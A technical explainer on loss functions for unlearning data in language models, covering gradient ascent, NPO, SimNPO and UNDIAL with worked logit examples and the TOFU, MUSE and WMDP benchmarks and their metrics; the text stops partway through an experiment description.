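# Unlearning losses that reshape logits, targets or token weights: UNDIAL, WGA, CE-U and SatImp

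## What unlearning asks of a language model and how it is measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses particular pieces of its training data, which for a large language model are stretches of text. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, give privacy as a reason to do this. Models trained on web pages can repeat people's names and addresses, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act let individuals ask for their personal data to be removed. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, also cite the recent copyright lawsuits against AI companies. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, are concerned with safety. They want to remove knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, because a user who tricks a model into answering gets little if the knowledge is gone.

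The clean solution is to delete the text from the training data and train again from scratch. Retraining a large model on request costs far too much, and requests keep coming. Lee and colleagues describe two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. GDPR allows 30 days for each, so the developer has to complete the first request before the second arrives.

The alternative that needs less compute is to train the model further for a short time with a loss function (the quantity that training reduces) designed to make the model stop reproducing the chosen text. UNDIAL, CE-U, WGA and SatImp are four such losses. They work on individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts.

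UNDIAL and CE-U change the training target. UNDIAL (Dong and colleagues) takes the model's own predictions, lowers the probability of the token that the model should stop producing, and trains the model to imitate the result. *CE-U* (Yang, 2025) sets that token's probability to zero in the target. WGA and SatImp keep an older method, gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely, but they vary how strongly it acts on each token. WGA, or weighted gradient ascent, from *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), weights each token by the model's current confidence in it. SatImp, from *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), combines a weight of that kind with one that favours unlikely tokens.

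"Calibration-based" is a loose label for the group. Calibration here means adjusting the aim or strength of the unlearning signal, not statistical calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Logits, softmax and the p − q rule

Given some text, a language model computes a raw score for every token that could come next. These scores are logits, written z. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

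p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities also have to sum to one, so a token can lose probability only if other tokens gain it.

Training compares p with a target distribution q, the probabilities that the model ought to have given. In ordinary training q is blunt: 1 for the token that actually came next in the text and 0 for everything else. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy:

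H(q, p) = −Σ_i q_i log p_i

When the target distribution q puts all its probability on y, the token that came next, cross-entropy reduces to −log p_y. For any q, cross-entropy is smallest when the model's distribution p equals q.

How does a training step move the logits? From the softmax formula, log p_i equals z_i minus log Σ_j exp(z_j). Put that into the cross-entropy, remember that the q_i sum to one, and the loss becomes log Σ_j exp(z_j) − Σ_i q_i z_i. Differentiating the first part with respect to z_i gives p_i, and the second part gives q_i. So the gradient on each logit is

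∂H/∂z_i = p_i − q_i

This rule is standard. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) uses it to train a small model to imitate a large model's probabilities, but swaps the letters and adds a temperature setting, which is 1 here. Training steps go against the gradient, so they push a token's logit down when the model gives the token more probability than the target does, and up when it gives less. The size of each push is the difference between the two probabilities.

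The derivation treats q as fixed. If q comes from the model being trained, the programmer has to apply a stop-gradient, which holds q constant during differentiation.

A four-token vocabulary is enough to illustrate the rule. Suppose a model has memorized the sentence "Hina Ameen was born in Karachi" (Ameen is an invented author from one of the benchmarks below), and only four cities can follow "in". The first target in the table is the ordinary one. The second is an unlearning target made up for this example, which gives Karachi a probability of 0.10.

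| Next token | Logit z | p | Ordinary q | p − q | Unlearning q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 4 | 0.83 | 1 | −0.17 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Lahore | 2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.50 | −0.39 |
| Cairo | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | −0.21 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | −0.13 |

Ordinary training would raise Karachi's logit slightly and lower the rest. Training toward the unlearning target lowers Karachi's logit and raises the rest, and the changes are much larger because the model's current probabilities are far from that target. One step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, takes Karachi's logit from 4 to 3.27 and its probability from 0.83 to about 0.63. The changes shrink as p approaches q and reach zero when the two are equal. Gradient ascent flips the signs in the ordinary column, so it has no target q at which to stop.

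In unlearning, the target token is the token in the unwanted text that the model should stop predicting, which here is Karachi. The literature also uses "target" for the target distribution, which is a different thing. The example moves four logits on their own, which real training cannot do. Training changes the model's internal weights, which all its predictions depend on, so lowering the probability of Karachi in one sentence also shifts what the model predicts in others.

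### What to forget and what to keep

That sharing is why unlearning takes two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples that the model should lose, and the retain set holds examples whose knowledge should survive. Many methods train on both at once:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The added term is retain regularization, weighted by λ. The retain loss can be the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set. Another common version compares the model's predictions on that set with those of a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. The p − q rule also applies to this version, with the reference model's probabilities as q.

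In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested both versions, using at most one retain example for each forget example so that the compute needed for unlearning would grow only with the amount of text to forget. They found that methods with a retain set did better than those without. They also warned that finding a suitable retain set will be difficult outside a benchmark, where none is provided.

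### Two goals that part company

Two goals for unlearning differ on how far to suppress the answer "Karachi". Under what Wang and colleagues call full removal, the model should perform as badly as possible on the forget set after unlearning. Under influence removal, the goal in the classical definition of machine unlearning, the model should behave as though it had never trained on the forget set. A model that had never read about Hina Ameen might still guess Karachi from her name and the size of the city. That guess would be correct behaviour under influence removal but a failure under full removal.

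Wang and colleagues adopt full removal because it simplifies the analysis, and say that the two goals typically lead to similar outcomes. The outcomes must agree at first, since any unlearning starts by making memorized text less likely. They diverge once the text is about as unlikely as it would be for a model that never saw it. Making the text even less likely is over-unlearning, which tends to damage unrelated abilities.

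Memorization and privacy scores can differ widely. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) scored unlearned models on memorization, where a higher number means that less of the forgotten material remains, and on privacy, using membership inference attacks, which try to infer from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. A model trained without the forget set, the ideal case for influence removal, scored 1.00 on privacy and only 0.31 on memorization. Gradient ascent with a retain term scored 0.97 on memorization, by far the most forgetting, but 0.003 on privacy. Its outputs almost completely revealed which texts it had been made to forget, because text with an abnormally low probability is as conspicuous as memorized text.

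The right goal depends on why the text must be removed. Someone who wants no trace of their medical records in a model has reason to want influence removal. If the text is about weapons, few people would mind if the model ended up with less knowledge of the subject than a model never trained on it.

### TOFU, MUSE and WMDP

Three benchmarks dominate the field, and they differ in which of these goals they can test. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, is the most controlled. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. They fixed birthplaces, genres, title words and other details in advance because a simpler prompt had produced authors born mostly in the 1970s whose books were full of "echoes" and "whispers". They then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs until the models could answer most of the questions. The task is to forget 2,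 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) and keep the rest.

The model can have learned about the invented authors only during fine-tuning, so a researcher can fine-tune a second copy without the forget set and see exactly what removing that set's influence should look like. This takes little compute for 4,000 short answers but would be infeasible for a model's full training data. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language-model unlearning.

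MUSE uses real text. One half consists of BBC news articles published after August 2023, the other of the Harry Potter books, with a fan wiki about the books as the retain set. The forget set of news articles alone runs to 0.8 million tokens, against 0.15 million in TOFU. Lee and colleagues judge the result on six criteria:

- the model no longer repeats the text verbatim
- it no longer answers questions about the content
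- an attacker cannot tell that the text was ever in the training data
- knowledge outside the forget set survives
- the method copes with larger forget sets
- it copes with several requests in a row

The third criterion tests influence removal directly. The membership attack tries to distinguish forgotten texts from texts the model never saw, and its success is scored so that 0.5 is no better than chance. MUSE's privacy-leakage score is the relative difference between the attack's success score on the unlearned model and on a retrained one. A leakage score near zero is good, a large negative score means the method unlearned too little, and a large positive score means it unlearned too much. Of the eight methods Lee and colleagues tested, most removed memorized text to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage.

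WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is closer to full removal. Its published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of dangerous knowledge, since a public list of the dangerous knowledge itself would help attackers. WMDP has no fine-tuning stage and no comparison model that never saw the material. Researchers take an existing model and try to lower its accuracy on WMDP while preserving its accuracy on a general knowledge test, usually MMLU. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. A score far below that wouldn't show better unlearning, since a model has to recognize the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

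Li and colleagues say that a low score suggests a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need. They add that a high score does not prove the model dangerous, because building a weapon takes more than answering questions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's collections of papers on hazardous topics as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. It reports accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions and on MMLU.

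### How to read the scores

Much of the evidence on the four losses comes as three numbers. Extraction strength (ES) measures how much of a text the model can complete from a partial prefix. Take a question whose answer is T tokens long and feed the model the question plus the first k tokens of the answer. The model continues, always choosing its most probable token. If k* is the smallest k for which it finishes the answer exactly, then

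ES = 1 − k*/T

An ES of 1 means that the model reproduces the whole answer word for word from the question alone. If the model also needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest, ES is 0.75. An ES of 0 means that the model cannot finish the answer however much of it the prompt includes. Researchers average ES over each set and look for a low value on the forget set and a high one on the retain set.

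Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, brought this measure into unlearning from earlier work on memorization. Of the several candidates they compared, ES was the most robust when they attacked the unlearned models. It is practical because it needs no retrained model for comparison. Without that reference, a lower score on the forget set always counts as better, so ES tends to favor full removal.

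ES requires exact wording, so a single mismatch late in the answer is enough to distort it, as *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out. If the model gets the 18th of 20 tokens wrong even when given the first 17, ES cannot exceed 0.1, although the model may know everything else in the sentence. A low ES on the forget set therefore shows that the model has stopped reciting the text, but it is less certain that the model has lost the facts.

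Forget quality (FQ) is TOFU's measure of influence removal. For each forget-set question, GPT-4 supplies a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same style. The truth ratio is the model's average probability for the wrong answers divided by its probability for the paraphrase, with adjustments for length. A model that retains facts about the author usually has a low ratio.

Maini and colleagues collect these ratios from the unlearned model and from one trained only on the retain set. They then apply a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. FQ is the p-value of that test. Higher is better, and a value below 0.05 is customarily taken to mean that the two models are distinguishable. In Maini and colleagues' demonstration, the test gave 0.90 for two models trained on the same retain data, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ when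 one model had trained on the forget set and the other had not. Because FQ varies so widely, papers often compare it by its exponent.

A value above 0.05 means only that the test found no difference. The test is far more likely to detect a given difference in the 10% task, which has 400 questions, than in the 1% task, which has 40, so FQ values from different tasks are hard to compare. The score falls both when a model forgets too little and when it overshoots, because its distribution of ratios is wrong in either case.

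Model utility (MU) measures how well the model retains what it should not forget. TOFU tests the model on three sets of questions, which cover the retain set, real authors and general facts about the world. For each set, it records the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a rescaled truth ratio. MU is the harmonic mean of these nine results and runs from 0 to 1. Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because one very low score pulls it down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30.

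An MU of 0.6 is hard to interpret without the same model's MU before unlearning, since even an untouched model falls well short of 1. MU also excludes the forget set, so a model can keep a good score while answering every question about a forgotten author with gibberish. MU has to be read alongside FQ because a high score on either is easy to achieve alone. A model left untouched, for example, keeps all its utility. In the original TOFU experiments, none of the four baseline methods reached an FQ of 0.05 on the 1% task, and on the larger tasks the models that achieved high FQ had become unusable.

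## Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Dong and colleagues credit Jang and colleagues (2023) with bringing gradient ascent (GA) to language models. Where ordinary training lowers −log p_y, GA lowers its negative:

L_GA = log p_y

With the signs of ordinary training reversed, the p − q rule gives the change in the logits for a step of size η:

Δz_y = −η (1 − p_y)

Δz_i = +η p_i  for every other token i

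The table below applies this step, with η = 1, to the four cities from the earlier example.

| Steps taken | p(Karachi) | log p(Karachi) | Next change to Karachi's logit | p(Lahore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.65 | −0.44 | −0.35 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −1.15 | −0.68 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.03 | −3.54 | −0.97 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | −9.28 | −1.00 | 0.996 |

The first steps change little because the model gives Karachi a high probability, so 1 − p_y is small. By the seventh step, the model has mostly forgotten the answer and training could reasonably stop, but the updates are approaching their maximum size. From then on, each step lowers Karachi's logit by about 1 and raises Lahore's by about 1, so log p(Karachi) drops by about 2. It can keep dropping indefinitely because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound.

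In a real model, those extra steps are over-unlearning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They ran GA on Llama-2-7B-chat with the TOFU benchmark. On the task of forgetting 1% of the data, forget quality (FQ) peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. On the 5% and 10% tasks, FQ never reached 0.05 before falling, and model utility (MU) went to zero. Stopping early helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop.

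Dong and colleagues saw this collapse in the outputs of a small GPT-Neo model. After five epochs (passes through the forget set) of GA, the model continued the start of an article about a video game by repeating the word "the" over and over. The collapse can also happen fast. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied GA to a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through another unlearning method, and its loss on the retain set climbed into the hundreds within about ten steps.

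### Two explanations of the damage

Why is GA so destructive? The people behind two of the four losses in this report give different answers. Wang and colleagues, who proposed WGA, look at the gradient with respect to the model's weights, θ:

∇_θ log p_y = (1/p_y) ∇_θ p_y

They blame the factor 1/p_y, which grows as the model forgets, from 1.2 to more than 10,000 in the table. Yang, who proposed CE-U, looks at the logits instead and describes a gradient that vanishes when the model is confident and explodes when it is not.

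Both are describing the same gradient. The factor 1/p_y multiplies ∇p_y, which shrinks as p_y does. From the softmax formula, the derivative of p_y with respect to its own logit is p_y(1 − p_y), and so

(1/p_y) × p_y(1 − p_y) = 1 − p_y

The large factor, 1/p_y, cancels before it reaches the logits. The push on the logits can never exceed 1, so "exploding" is too strong a word for it. Over the ten steps in the table, the push grows about sixfold, while 1/p_y grows almost 9,000-fold.

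GA therefore does harm by continuing at full strength on tokens that the model has already forgotten. Zhang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simple linear classifier. Once the classifier has forgotten an example, the GA gradient for that example stays roughly constant in size, so the classifier can drift from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps. Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that gradients on a language model's weights may still become very large partway through a run. If so, the cause is how strongly the logits respond to changes in the weights.

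Wang and colleagues' benchmark results support this reading. They capped the overall gradient norm at 1, which should have limited any gradient explosion, and added a retain term. Gradient ascent still reduced model utility to zero on the 5% and 10% TOFU tasks.

### Gradient difference

The obvious repair is to train on the retain set at the same time. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, does this with the ordinary next-token loss:

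L_GradDiff = log p(forget text) − λ log p(retain text)

GradDiff's retain loss cannot go below zero and starts close to it, because the model already knows the retain set. Its gradient is therefore weak until unlearning has done some damage. The forget term can fall without limit, so a large enough fall can outweigh any finite damage to the retain set. Suppose λ is 1 and the probability of a typical retain token drops from 0.99 to 0.05. That adds about 3 to the loss, but the total loss is still lower than before once log p on the forget text has fallen by more than 3. A larger λ gives retain damage more weight but doesn't limit how much damage the forget term can offset. The loss doesn't directly protect knowledge that the retain set doesn't cover.

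Results vary widely between datasets. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on the 5% TOFU task, where the original model had an MU of 0.62. GA reduced it to 0.00 and GradDiff only to 0.56, but under GradDiff the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on the retain set fell from 0.98 to 0.42. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, the retain term hardly helped, and the score for knowledge that should survive fell from 67 to 0.13. Yin and colleagues also saw utility collapse under GradDiff in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

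### From preference pairs to NPO

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for aligning models with human preferences. DPO trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Let p be the model's probability for a whole answer (the product of its token probabilities) and p_ref the reference model's probability for the same answer. The DPO loss is

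L_DPO = −(1/β) log σ( β log [p(preferred) / p_ref(preferred)] − β log [p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected)] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, and the rejected answer less probable, relative to the reference model.

A forget set has only rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred term and doubled what was left:

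L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ( −β log(p/p_ref) ) = (2/β) log( 1 + (p/p_ref)^β )

Unlike log p, this loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives

∇L_NPO = w ∇log p,  where w = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

Since ∇log p is the GA gradient, NPO is gradient ascent with a variable strength w. At the start, p equals p_ref, so w is 1 and NPO's gradient is the same as GA's. As the answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, w falls towards zero.

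β sets how quickly that happens. Take a 20-token answer in which every token has lost half its probability. The whole answer is then about a million times less likely than before. With β = 1 the weight is about 0.000002, and unlearning of this answer has effectively stopped. With β = 0.1, the value Dong and colleagues used, the weight is still 0.4, and with β = 0.01 it is 0.93.

In the limit of small β, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Any fixed ratio raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so w tends to 2/(1 + 1) = 1 however unlikely the answer has become. The loss itself shows the same thing. For small β, (p/p_ref)^β is approximately 1 + β log(p/p_ref), and substituting this gives

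L_NPO ≈ (2/β) log 2 + log p − log p_ref

Only log p changes during training, and that is the GA loss.

At ordinary values of β, the fading weight greatly slows the drift. Once p is far below p_ref, w is roughly 2(p/p_ref)^β, so each drop in log p makes the next one smaller, and the total drop grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression. Assuming that the forget examples have little in common with each other, they showed that the distance from the starting model grows linearly under GA and logarithmically under NPO.

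The TOFU experiments agree with the theory. On the 5% task, only the NPO variants reached an FQ above 0.05, and on the 10% task, only NPO with a retain term did so while keeping most of the model's utility. These comparisons use the epoch with each method's best FQ, so they don't show how hard it would be to find that epoch in practice. If anything, this favours GA, because NPO's scores, unlike GA's, held steady over several epochs.

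One weakness of NPO's formula is that it gives the whole answer a single weight, w, so tokens that are already suppressed get the same weight as tokens the model still has memorized. Wang and colleagues later tried computing the weight separately for each token.

### Does NPO only delay the collapse?

Dong and colleagues' main objection to NPO is that it slows the collapse without preventing it, because logarithmic growth is slow but never stops. They tracked how far the unlearned model was from MUSE's reference models during training. At first the NPO model barely changed on the forget set. It then unlearned for a short time before collapsing, and even a slight overshoot did severe damage.

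Their GPT-Neo experiment shows how narrow the window can be. The original model scored 0.72 on MAUVE, which compares generated text with human text. After one epoch of NPO, MAUVE was 0.69 and the extraction score, which measures how much memorized text the model reproduces, had fallen from 0.20 to 0.11. After the second epoch, MAUVE was 0.03 and the extraction score was 0.04.

This is strong evidence against NPO on its own. Most people add a retain term, though, and that helps NPO more than GA because NPO's loss can fall only a limited amount. It starts at (2/β) log 2, about 14 per answer when β = 0.1, and cannot go below zero. If the total loss ends below where it began, the average retain loss cannot have risen by more than 14/λ, where λ is the weight on the retain term. With λ = 5, that limit is about 3 for a whole answer. GradDiff, which adds a retain term to GA, has no such limit because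 GA's loss can fall indefinitely.

Zhang and colleagues found that increasing the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both FQ and MU on the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it, so the model behaves much like one that never saw the forget set. Increasing the weight to 5 made FQ worse. But on the much harder task of forgetting half of TOFU, a weight of 5 gave an FQ above 0.05 and an MU above 0.55, and a weight of 12 did the same for forgetting 90%.

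Dong and colleagues accept that retain terms reduce the collapse, but report that variants with these terms still do worse than UNDIAL on MUSE and also collapse when deletion requests arrive one after another. When Wang and colleagues used NPO with a retain term on the 5% TOFU task, Llama-2-7B's extraction strength on the retain set still fell from 0.83 to 0.17. The model kept most of its MU (0.53, down from 0.63) but could recite far less of the retain set. A retain term and careful tuning can contain the problem for a single request, but the right settings depend on how much the model has to forget, and a developer without a benchmark has no retrained model to tune against.

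### SimNPO: dropping the reference model

Fan and colleagues attribute some of NPO's problems to its reference model. Because p equals p_ref at the start, every forget example begins with a weight of 1, however well the model has memorized it. NPO therefore behaves like GA in the first epoch and does some of its damage before the weights fall. Since it measures each answer's probability relative to p_ref, it also keeps lowering the probability of answers that were unlikely to begin with. When they split the 5% TOFU forget set by answer length, NPO's FQ was 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter half.

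Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the comparison with the answer's average log-probability per token. For an answer of n tokens,

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) log σ( −(β/n) log p − γ )

The margin γ demands further suppression when it is above zero, which costs utility, and Fan and colleagues normally leave it at zero. The gradient is again the GA gradient times a weight:

w = (1/n) × 2p^(β/n) / (1 + p^(β/n))

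The quantity p^(1/n) is the typical probability of one token in the answer. From the first step, SimNPO gives less weight to answers the model was never sure of, and less weight to long answers than to short ones. If the model has memorized the text perfectly, p is close to 1 and the weight starts at 1/n, so apart from the division by length, SimNPO begins at full strength too. Length normalization seems to account for part of the benefit, since Fan and colleagues found that dividing by length also improved plain GradDiff.

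On the 5% TOFU task, SimNPO scored 0.99 on forget quality (FQ) and 0.58 on model utility (MU), while NPO scored 0.79 and 0.57. Both FQ values are far above 0.05, so the gap between them means little. The difference is clearer on the Harry Potter data, where SimNPO kept a retain-set knowledge score of 48, compared with 24 for NPO and 67 before unlearning.

### Training the model to answer "I don't know"

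A developer can avoid gradient ascent by training the model to answer each question in the forget set with a replacement such as "I don't know". The loss is the ordinary −log p of the replacement, so training has a target and can stop when the model reaches it.

However, training on a replacement answer can damage the model early. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) shows that the absolute values of the gradients on all the logits sum to 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the next token in the replacement answer. Before unlearning, p is near zero, so the sum is near its maximum of 2. A retain term that compares the model with its original version contributes nothing at first, because the model hasn't changed yet. In the paper's experiment, the model lost utility early and did not recover it. The paper proposes measuring the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence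 instead, which makes the initial gradients much smaller. For p = 0.001, their absolute values sum to about 0.007 rather than 2.

Training on replacement answers can also leave the old answer in the model. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B this way for the 5% TOFU task, the model's extraction strength on the forget set rose from 0.77 to 0.84. A likely reason is that the loss isn't computed on the old answer's tokens. A model may learn to start with "I don't know" and still complete the original text if someone supplies the first few words.

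DPO addresses this by using both answers. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes the usual setup, in which each forget-set answer is the rejected response and an "I don't know" answer is the preferred one. Yang objects that this brings gradient ascent back, since the part of the DPO gradient that lowers the rejected answer's probability is the GA gradient multiplied by a sigmoid. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) combines the two approaches more explicitly by adding losses on safe answers to GA in the hope of steering it.

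Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with "I don't know" answers or DPO also tended to say they didn't know the answers to common-sense questions unrelated to the forget set. They consider this tolerable if the only aim is to keep the model from producing certain content. It is a failure if the aim is influence removal, because a model that never saw the text would usually give a fluent wrong guess.

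## UNDIAL: imitating the model's own output with the target token marked down

A model trained to answer "I don't know" has a definite target, but one far from anything it would normally write. UNDIAL, short for unlearning via self-distillation with adjusted logits, builds a closer target from the model's own predictions. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's probabilities. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student.

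Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) first called the method "deliberate imagination" in *Unmemorization in Large Language Models via Self-Distillation and Deliberate Imagination*. They compared it to a schoolteacher who needs an example of a British postcode and makes up "ABC123", which shows the class roughly what a postcode looks like without revealing anyone's address. They renamed the method UNDIAL in October 2024 and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

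### Building the target

UNDIAL handles each passage in the forget set as follows:

1. Run the frozen original model on the passage. At each position, it gives a logit to every token that could come next.
2. Subtract a constant g (γ in the paper) from the logit of the token that really does come next. Leave the other logits alone.
3. Apply softmax to the adjusted logits. The result is the target distribution q.
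4. Train the model so that its own distribution p moves towards q.

In the example with four cities, the targets come out like this:

| Next token | Logit z | p | q with g = 3 | q with g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karachi | 4 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.0002 |
| Lahore | 2 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Cairo | 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Oslo | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The probability Karachi loses goes to the other cities in proportion to what they already had, so Lahore stays 2.7 times as likely as Cairo. The first preprint instead adds g to every logit except the target token's, which gives the same target distribution because only the differences between logits matter.

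The loss is the cross-entropy between the target and the model's current distribution, added up over the positions t in the passage:

L_UNDIAL = Σ_t H(q_t, p_t)

By the p − q rule, the first step of size 1 with g = 3 lowers Karachi's logit by 0.63. Gradient ascent would lower it by only 0.17. As with any fixed target, the updates then shrink toward zero as p approaches q. If a step takes Karachi's probability below 0.20, p − q becomes negative and the next step raises it again.

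This end point depends on the teacher being frozen. If the programmer recomputed q from the current model at every step, the target for Karachi's logit would always be g below its current value, relative to the other logits, and training would keep pushing the logit down. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports a similar failure with another edited target. When the target changed along with the model, the output tended to collapse to the most common token, so the paper's method builds its target from the initial model and keeps it fixed.

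### "Who's Harry Potter" and its altered labels

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) had already used altered labels to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. It gave two examples of why gradient ascent was unsuitable. If a character in the book says "My name is Harry", penalizing "Harry" mostly damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is". Harry's best friends in the books are Ron and Hermione, so making "Ron" less likely just makes the model answer "Hermione".

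They wanted each label to be the token that a model would predict if it had never been trained on the books, and they estimated it in two ways. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and marked down any token whose logit rose, taking the rise as a sign of Harry Potter knowledge. They also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary that paired about 1,500 expressions from the books with generic substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts", and ran the original model on the translated text. The most likely token after both adjustments became the label. Fine-tuning on these labels took about 150 steps and one GPU-hour.

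The model's familiarity score, based on its completions of 300 prompts about the Harry Potter books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, fell from 0.577 to 0.557. But the model still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes how questions in Russian easily elicited facts about Harry Potter after unlearning had seemed to succeed, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues that removing the books is harder than reported.

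UNDIAL needs neither a dictionary nor a second model trained on the unwanted text. Dong and colleagues consider such a model a security risk, because anyone who obtained it would have the data that the developer wanted to remove. UNDIAL's labels are whole distributions rather than the single tokens that Eldan and Russinovich used, so they preserve more of what the model knows about plausible continuations.

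Because of this simplification, UNDIAL doesn't estimate what a model that had never seen the text would predict. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a probability of 0.60 and "Hermione" 0.39. With g = 10, UNDIAL's target gives "Hermione" about 0.97, which is the outcome Eldan and Russinovich were trying to avoid.

### The limit of a fixed subtraction

How far does subtracting g reduce the target token's probability? Before the subtraction, p_y is exp(z_y) divided by the sum of exp(z_i) over all tokens. Subtracting g multiplies exp(z_y) by e^−g and leaves the other terms unchanged. Dividing everything by the original sum gives

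q_y = p_y e^−g / (1 − p_y + p_y e^−g)

The formula is easier to read as odds, the probability of the token divided by the probability of everything else:

q_y / (1 − q_y) = e^−g × p_y / (1 − p_y)

Setting g to 3 therefore divides the odds by about 20, and setting it to 10 divides them by about 22,000. How much the token's probability changes depends heavily on its initial value.

| Original p_y | q_y with g = 3 | q_y with g = 10 |
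|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.000005 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.0004 |
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.31 |

The bottom row is a problem because thoroughly memorized text is full of tokens with probabilities like 0.9999. With g = 3, a model that matched its target perfectly would still recite a 20-token answer made up of such tokens with a probability of 0.96. Even with g = 10, the memorized token would have a probability of 0.31 and would remain the model's first choice unless a single alternative had a higher probability.

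*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes another form of this difficulty, in which even large changes to a token's logit hardly change its probability when that probability is close to one. Its method avoids the problem by penalizing the gap between logits directly.

A larger g suppresses the confident tokens but lowers the others too far. A model that had never seen the text might reasonably give some of its words a probability of 0.10, and with g = 10 UNDIAL trains the model to give them almost no probability. The same value of g can therefore be too weak for memorized tokens and too strong for ordinary ones.

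Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, choose the subtraction separately for each token. They want the target token's probability always to be 1/|V|, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The odds formula shows how much to subtract:

g = log[p_y / (1 − p_y)] + log(|V| − 1)

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that comes to 19.6 when p_y is 0.9999 and 8.2 when it is 0.10. Unilogit also recomputes its target from the current model at every step. The target token's logit can't keep falling without limit, as it would under a fixed subtraction, because 1/|V| stays the same throughout training.

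Vasilev and colleagues also measured how far UNDIAL's targets were from a retrained model's predictions, using 100 samples from the news half of MUSE. Lowering g brought the targets closer to the retrained model's predictions, but never closer than the original model's predictions were, which UNDIAL's targets equal at g = 0. This is a poor result for influence removal, and it suggests that marking down every token in a news article suppresses many words that any competent model would predict.

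### Extraction from GPT-Neo

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo models, which are known to have memorized the 15,000 passages of 200 tokens each in a public data-extraction challenge. They measured forgetting with extraction likelihood (EL). They gave the model a prefix of a passage, let it continue, and calculated what fraction of the three-token sequences in its continuation also appeared in the real one. EL is the average of that fraction over prefixes of different lengths. Unlike extraction strength, it counts partial matches.

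Each model also continued 5,000 openings from Wikipedia articles. MAUVE measures how similar these continuations are to human text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the generated text is. Low perplexity usually means fluent text, but a model that repeats one word over and over also scores low, so the table includes the share of repeated three-token sequences. The last column is the average accuracy on six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

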